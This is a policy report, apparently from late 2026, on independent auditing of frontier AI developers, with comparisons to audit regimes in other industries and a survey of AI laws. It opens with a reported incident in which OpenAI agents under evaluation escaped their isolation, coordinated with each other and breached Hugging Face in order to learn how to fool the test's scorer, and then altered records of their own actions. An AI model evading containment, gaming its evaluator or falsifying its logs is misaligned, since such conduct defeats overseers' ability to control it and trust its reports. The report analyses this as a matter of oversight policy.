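In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through an internal service, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

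OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

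The table lists the main failings that emerged afterwards and how an audit in the months before the breach might have dealt with them.

| What went wrong | Could an audit have found it in advance? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models but not in these evaluations | Yes, by comparing a list of all evaluations with a list of the monitored ones |
| The safeguards on its public products did not cover these internal tests | Yes, although testing a model's full abilities requires turning some safeguards off |
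| An internal team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about them or grasp their significance | Perhaps, if the auditors had interviewed that team in June |
| On-call staff examined an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue | Not the decision itself, but perhaps unclear rules about when to stop |
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for improper shortcuts | Perhaps, with access to training records and a good idea of what to look for |
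| The barriers depended on software with unknown security flaws | Not the flaws, but an auditor could have questioned the reliance on a shared service |
| Hundreds of agents began working together | Probably not in this form |

The missing monitoring was probably the most useful thing an auditor could have found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI made it with hindsight. Still, an auditor could have found the gap without predicting what the agents would do.

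An auditor could also have asked what agents did when a task was impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other during the breach.

The warning signs would have been harder for an audit to detect. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The first message dated from 12 May, so an audit that finished in April would not have found it. Even in June, auditors would have had to speak to the right people or happen to look at the right logs. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't confirm within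 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

METR, an outside group, had already warned of this kind of danger in general terms, but it could not have said which test would go wrong or when. Its four-company pilot, which included OpenAI, had found a small rogue deployment plausible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

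The outside investigation after the breach was not an audit of the organisation either. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI use for their analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information. Redwood Research lists seven questions within the scope, mostly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. Most of what the public knows about the organisational failings therefore comes from OpenAI.

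The investigators were originally meant to spend two days on site. They first worked with about 285 records of agents' activity and eventually had about 1,300, after OpenAI invited them back twice. They learned only on the last visit that a word they had taken for the phase of a project was an agent's name. In about 7% of the records, agents had altered small parts of the account of their own actions. The investigators found only obvious changes but could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not run the model that was mainly responsible. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, search training data and interview staff, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

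### Findings that go out of date

The findings of a slow investigation may be out of date by the time they appear. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, including incidents that harmed other companies. OpenAI published its safety report on Astra on 3 September and updated it on three more days that month. The updates corrected some health test scores, replaced some alignment tests with newer versions, and added sections on two related models and a new product.

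Repeating every test after every change to a model would be expensive. But a finding that the company has no clear rule for stopping an evaluation stays valid until the company writes one. Findings about organisations tend to last longer than findings about models, so pursuing them is a better use of auditors' time when auditors are scarce.

### Too few auditors

Nobody can give a firm count of qualified assessors, because the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit and no accreditation scheme that defines who is qualified. Known assessments give some idea of the workload. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks to answer one main question. If a full audit had ten questions of that size, and five developers each had an audit every six months, the work would occupy about 60 people full time.

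Sixty people is not many for an industry of this size, but they would need unusual skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can properly audit a job they don't understand. AI companies want to hire many of the same people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations pool their experts in consortia or subcontract specialised work. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would help keep auditors independent but reduce the number available at first.

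AI can do some of an auditor's work, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. Many records of the agents under investigation ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search them and summarise what they found. Redwood Research says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without this help. But the Sol agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The Sol agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

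GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would reduce that risk, though that model might still make similar mistakes.

AI assistants are most useful to auditors when they point to something a person can check. If an assistant flags ten suspicious passages and nine turn out to be harmless, the tenth may still justify the effort of checking them all. An assistant's report that it found nothing is much weaker evidence. Auditors could measure how weak it is by planting known examples of misbehaviour among the records and counting how many the assistant misses.

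## Who checks the auditors: lessons from finance, factories, medical devices and aircraft

In most industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. Even without bribery, lenient auditors win more business, and strict ones relax their standards or leave the market.

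Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to be strict, because a certificate from an auditor known to be lenient ought to be worth little. The strength of this incentive depends on who wants the certificate. Investors may care whether an audit was done well, but a company that needs a document to satisfy a regulator will probably want the cheapest one the regulator accepts.

Refusing payment doesn't make an AI auditor fully independent of the developer. METR took no fee for its study at Anthropic, but it could not have done the work if Anthropic had refused it access. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess. By that definition, even an honest auditor is a second party if the developer hires it.

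### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

The system's rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the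 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for two years, and the rest carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

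1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
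4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the old system often reported false results. For particulate air pollution, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Back-checkers who measured the same plants found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

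The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the experiment. Some misreporting continued, with auditors still putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new rules, mainly because they put less pollution into the water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably changed what plants did mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator rarely took its harshest measures over small violations, but when a plant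 exceeded a limit more than tenfold, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. Their tentative estimate puts the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The new rules did not address missing audits, and in the first year more than a quarter of the plants in each group submitted none.

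### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge AI developers a levy and pay the auditors from it. If the work needed 60 people, as in the rough estimate above, at $500,000 each, it would cost $30 million a year before computing costs, which frontier developers could easily afford. Auditors would no longer have to worry about their fees, but they would still need a legal right of access.

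Someone other than the developer could choose the auditor, too. Drawing an auditor at random every year would be wasteful, because an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems and meet its security rules. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. A chemist can go back to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second team of AI auditors could rerun a test on a stored copy of the model or compare a report with the original logs, which would expose invented results and much carelessness. But nobody can directly measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest teams may disagree about it. A bonus for accuracy could then reward auditors for agreeing with the back-checkers instead.

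A theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, cited by Duflo and colleagues, could solve part of this problem. The overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. AI researchers already plant flaws in models to test auditing methods. An overseer could do the same to test whether auditors find flaws and are willing to report them, as long as the auditors could not tell which flaws were planted.

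### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it advice. According to FindLaw, it billed Enron $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so upsetting the client put both fees at risk. Enron used partnerships to keep debt off its books and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents as investigators closed in. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* recounts that the scandal destroyed the firm and 28,000 of its employees lost their jobs.

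Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit body decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for it. But the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Congress did not require them to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, spoke in favour of the idea.

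*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board's inspectors saw audits continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms. That is encouraging, although the board is also judging the results of its own supervision.

Overseers can also change. In June 2026 the chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) outlined plans to revamp its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August the board was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). These plans don't prove that supervision will weaken, but a similar board for AI would need protection from the industry and from changes of government.

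### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required manufacturers of such devices to get approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a government authorises but the manufacturer chooses and pays. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

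TÜV Rheinland mainly checked PIP's quality system and design documents, and it usually announced its visits. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

One patient argued in court that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to look at such records, test devices or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland could therefore miss the fraud while following much of the procedure the law required.

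Under the EU's newer medical device rules, which took effect in 2021, certifiers must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. Governments also supervise the certifiers more closely, but manufacturers still choose and pay them. Certifiers could not keep up with the added work, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

An AI developer could repeat PIP's trick by showing auditors a safer model than the one it runs. Surprise checks of the model in use, and of purchase and computing records, would make this much harder.

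### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. Boeing therefore paid many of the people who checked its aircraft on the government's behalf.

The 737 MAX had a new automatic system that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single faulty sensor. Boeing made this system more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn how powerful it had become. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The conflict of interest was one cause. The FAA had also handed Boeing so much of the certification work that it no longer knew which parts of the design needed its attention.

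Congress changed the rules in 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees who do delegated work, managers may not interfere with them, and the agency has to review critical new design features before it delegates them. Congress did not abolish delegation. The FAA's acting head had said that taking over all the work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Governments will also be tempted to rely on AI developers' staff, who know the models best. A regulator that does so needs enough experts of its own to recognise when a small change to a model or its software has made an earlier safety assessment useless.

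### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a more direct precedent because it covers AI itself. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool, but the law does not require any particular audit result.

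*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Employers that published nothing may still have complied, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many employers are breaking the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

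A longer search produced broadly similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for reports over about 18 months and found 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The audits were also weak. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and some used test data instead of the employer's own records. Most of the reported results satisfied the four-fifths rule, but Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools might often fail it if applicants with missing data were counted.

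Not publishing an audit made financial sense for employers. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with bad numbers might help somebody bring such a case.

New York City relied almost entirely on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law, yet when state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department in charge. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the state's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

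People who worked under the law were disappointed as well. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law did not create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote that the law had "resoundingly failed" to build a robust system of third-party auditing that made hiring fairer.

Some of these mistakes would be easy to avoid with frontier AI. There are few developers, so a regulator could name the companies that need an audit and keep all the reports in one place. Officials who can read the reports critically would be harder to find.

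### Why the UL mark worked

Manufacturers also pay for the safety testing of electrical goods, yet most people regard that system as a success. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to investigate the fire risk from the new electric lighting. He opened a laboratory the following year with their support. Insurers had to pay for fires, so they wanted it to reject dangerous products.

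UL later came to depend on manufacturers' fees, but insurers, shops and building inspectors asked for its mark and so had reason to care whether it was reliable. UL's inspectors visited factories without notice and could withdraw the mark. Defects in appliances also tended to become obvious, through shocks or fires, and investigators could often trace the cause. Federal officials now check the testing laboratories too.

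The evidence for UL is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because no one ran a similar experiment. Better wiring, building codes and smoke alarms also made homes safer. Still, UL's history suggests that an auditor can stay strict while taking money from the companies it checks, if other customers rely on its results and can find out when they are wrong. The second condition is a problem for AI, because a model that helps one user in a million plan an attack may look safe for years, while a toaster that catches fire is hard to miss.

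### Proposals for AI auditors

AI audits have few of these protections. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that most proposed policies contained little about auditors' qualifications, independence or quality control, and that legislation had focused on independence.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to write and update the rules for AI audits. The paper calls the current practice of producing separate standards "actively harmful" because it leaves companies with inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. It notes that ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image recognition and image generation within about a year, so an audit standard written for ChatGPT's first version would soon have been useless. A board could issue guidance as new questions arose, like the board that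 sets American accounting standards. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would take part.

Manheim and colleagues also argue that the rules should require auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff feel able to raise concerns. They say confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what an auditor is not allowed to tell them. They also say that if an auditor finds a dangerous fault, the report should mention it even if the company fixes it before release. METR did something similar when it published its verdict on Anthropic's uncorrected risk report.

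The proposed board would mostly write and interpret rules, and its proponents admit that it would not by itself prevent industry capture. The cases above suggest that writing and interpreting rules is not enough, since PIP's certifier and the auditors in Gujarat both had rules to follow. A board for AI would be much more useful if it could also reopen finished audits, repeat some of the tests and bar auditors who had misreported the results, as the PCAOB can in finance.

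Accreditation is another common proposal, and Groves and colleagues asked 15 professionals and experts about it. Most agreed that AI assessors need technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience of managing risk, but they did not agree on how much of each assessors need or who should certify them. Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying individuals or accrediting their organisations would help but is not "a silver bullet". They recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, since someone who can assess a bank's lending software may know little about social media. They also want the profession to develop shared norms and an ethical culture.

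A professional body could make honesty matter to an auditor's standing among colleagues, which a government can't easily do. It could also support a member who loses work for reporting bad news. But accreditation would not have stopped the PIP scandal, because TÜV Rheinland already had official approval. Accreditation mainly keeps out incompetent auditors, so someone still needs to check the work of competent auditors who have bad incentives.

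Requiring companies to rotate auditors has a similar limit. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years, and the auditors misreported anyway, presumably because a reputation for leniency helped them win work from other plants. The EU makes most listed companies change audit firms after ten years, or somewhat longer in some cases. For AI, rotation could reduce the risk of capture, but it would do little to reduce auditors' financial incentive to be lenient if the developer still chose the replacement.

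### Five developers and a handful of auditors

All of this may seem to need a bigger industry than frontier AI. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, so a firm that lost one client could find another. Frontier AI has perhaps five leading developers and not many more organisations that can assess them properly. An auditor assigned to one developer this year would expect to audit it again soon, and might hope to work for it in between. Barring an auditor for bad work could remove a large part of the world's auditing capacity. Strict rules might also reduce the number of auditors, as happened with medical devices in Europe.

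The size of the auditor shortage depends partly on who counts as an auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) lists 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. Most of them could not test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but some could check records, interview staff or examine a company's decision-making. That would free the few specialists for the work that needs them.

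Oversight is also easier in some ways when there are few developers and auditors. If five developers each had two audits a year, an overseer could check all ten instead of a random fifth. A regulator could also choose the auditor instead of leaving that to the developer. Even with only two qualified auditors, it could assign one and ask the other to repeat the most important tests. The market for financial audits has been concentrated for decades, and four firms audit most large listed companies. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in such markets, but say American experience shows it is not enough without a regulator.

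A small market produces too few audits to identify dishonest auditors statistically. In Gujarat, thousands of readings showed which auditors were misreporting. Two or three audits of AI developers would reveal very little about an auditor's honesty, unless the overseer had planted a good number of flaws for the auditor to find.

The back-checkers should not be competing with the auditors for contracts. Government institutes that already test models are the obvious candidates, and they would play the role that the engineering colleges played in Gujarat. They would need to pay well enough that their staff were not hoping for jobs at the AI companies.

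## Laws and pledges that call for frontier AI audits

As of early December 2026, Illinois was the only American state with a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier AI developers, and the audits are not required until 2028. Other governments rely on companies' disclosures, on promises to hire an auditor, or on officials who test models themselves. The table compares the main instruments, several of which define a frontier model by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train it.

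| Instrument | Who is covered | What the company must publish | Who audits or tests | When duties begin | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Nobody | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same documents | Nobody | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
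| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same documents, plus a redacted audit report and a summary | A third party that the developer chooses and pays, every year | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Federal testing framework | Developers of top models that agree to take part | Few details are public | The government, up to 30 days before release | Ordered in June 2026 | None in principle, because it is voluntary |
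| White House accord | The six companies that signed | A roadmap for technical safety controls | An external auditor that each company hires | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | External evaluators, with exceptions; the EU's AI Office can also test | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

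### Disclosure in California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits. The law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two levels of duty. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each release, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" developer, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

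The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes some of the harms that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover, such as addiction to AI.

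SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it does not require the company to use third parties. The report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and a company could apparently report that none were.

SB 53 turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework and can change it, even to drop an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

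New York's legislators first passed a much stronger law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop. It also required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them.

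None of these provisions survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the frameworks and transparency reports the law requires are identical to California's.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's law in a few ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will fund it. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. This requirement is less demanding than a licence,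 because a company only has to file the statement and pay its share of the costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The new office can also write rules, including extra reporting requirements. It could probably ask for more information about outside testing, but the text does not clearly allow it to order an audit. The law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

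### The Illinois audit

Illinois added that mechanism with little opposition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a shift from companies describing their own compliance to outsiders checking it.

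The audit covers compliance with one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains most of the duties that California also imposes. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and list any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

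This is mainly a compliance review, so the auditor would not have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and a company with an undemanding framework would pass more easily.

The audit could be more searching than it first appears, because the section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the company's public claims are honest, and must receive unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. An auditor might have to judge a discrepancy like the one between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. The Act protects statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so Anthropic would probably have been safe, but the public would have had a professional opinion on the discrepancy.

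The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. A company may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which are reasonable precautions against leaks. But the Act mentions only materials and does not expressly entitle auditors to test an unreleased model or interview its developers. METR's investigations depended heavily on interviews, so this gap could matter a lot if a company refused to cooperate.

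The protections for independence are also incomplete. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Yet the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Illinois adopted none of the measures that reduced false reporting in Gujarat, such as central payment and back-checks. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" but creates no body to decide who has it.

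Even the ban on financial interests may cause disputes, because the Act does not define "financial interest". Anthropic and Accenture, for instance, both plan to invest heavily in their evaluation partnership. Before Accenture could audit Anthropic in Illinois, the state may have to decide whether this gives either company a financial interest in the other.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but nothing in the audit provisions requires the company to give them one. A simple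 amendment requiring this would let officials check whether the redactions are justified.

Illinois requires the audit, but a company can still release its models if the audit finds serious failings. The law therefore falls between voluntary standards and prohibition. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks the framework, and the published report might provide useful evidence.

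### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

All three laws define a critical safety incident the same way. The July 2026 breach, in which one company's agents attacked another company unprompted, is a good test of that definition because most people would expect a safety law to cover it.

Three parts of the definition clearly do not fit. No injury resulted from stolen model weights, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the loss of control hurt no one. That leaves the fourth part, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

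Lawyers could argue either way about whether a company would have to disclose this incident. The agents got around restrictions and altered parts of the account of their actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not deception. But exploiting a flaw in a network barrier is not necessarily deception, and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in that test, so a company that wanted to stay silent would have a reasonable argument.

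New York's original text would have handled the case much better. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Legislators dropped that definition to make compliance easier, but it would have covered the most important incident of the following year.

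### Auditors on site in California

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to place outside auditors in major AI companies. The bill, AB 1, is co-sponsored by the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, 2026). It would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says state officials could halt a model's training in an emergency.

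That emergency power would take California well beyond Illinois. Auditors present during training could raise an alarm in time for an official to stop the run, even if the company disagreed. The power would also answer the objection that embedded evaluators depend on the goodwill of a company that can send them away.

The bill is at the very start of the process. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Newsom leaves office that month, so his successor will decide whether to sign anything that passes. White also describes State Senator Josh Becker's separate proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit companies' use of computing resources. California's legislators will consider the first bill, a strong form of steering, in the same session as Becker's, a form of containment.

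In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described them as the first American standards for independent third-party audits of AI. The registry could help to show which auditors are qualified, a judgement the Illinois law leaves to the companies.

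Congress might overrule the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. No member had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered the Illinois Act, it would suspend the country's first compulsory frontier audits before they started.

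Federal legislators have also proposed mandatory safety reviews. In September 2025, for example, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Congress had not enacted such a requirement by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when the new Congress opens on 3 January will lapse.

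### Licensing without a licence

In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump called for a voluntary framework under which the government could have access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any intention of requiring a licence.

The government used much more forceful methods that month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

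The argument is persuasive because other companies will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review once a government has taken a competitor's best products off the market for nearly three weeks. A developer that needs official approval to avoid the same treatment is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

The government's AI testing lacks some features of a good licensing system, though. An aircraft manufacturer can read the standard its product must meet, and the regulator must follow a published procedure. With AI, the public does not know what the government tests for or what counts as passing. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details, so outsiders cannot tell whether a delay reflects a real danger, a diplomatic concern or a political dispute.

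States cannot readily stop a dangerous release, although they have published rules and Illinois has an independent check. The federal government has shown that it can stop one, but it has no public standard for deciding when to do so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates or penalties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force in early December.

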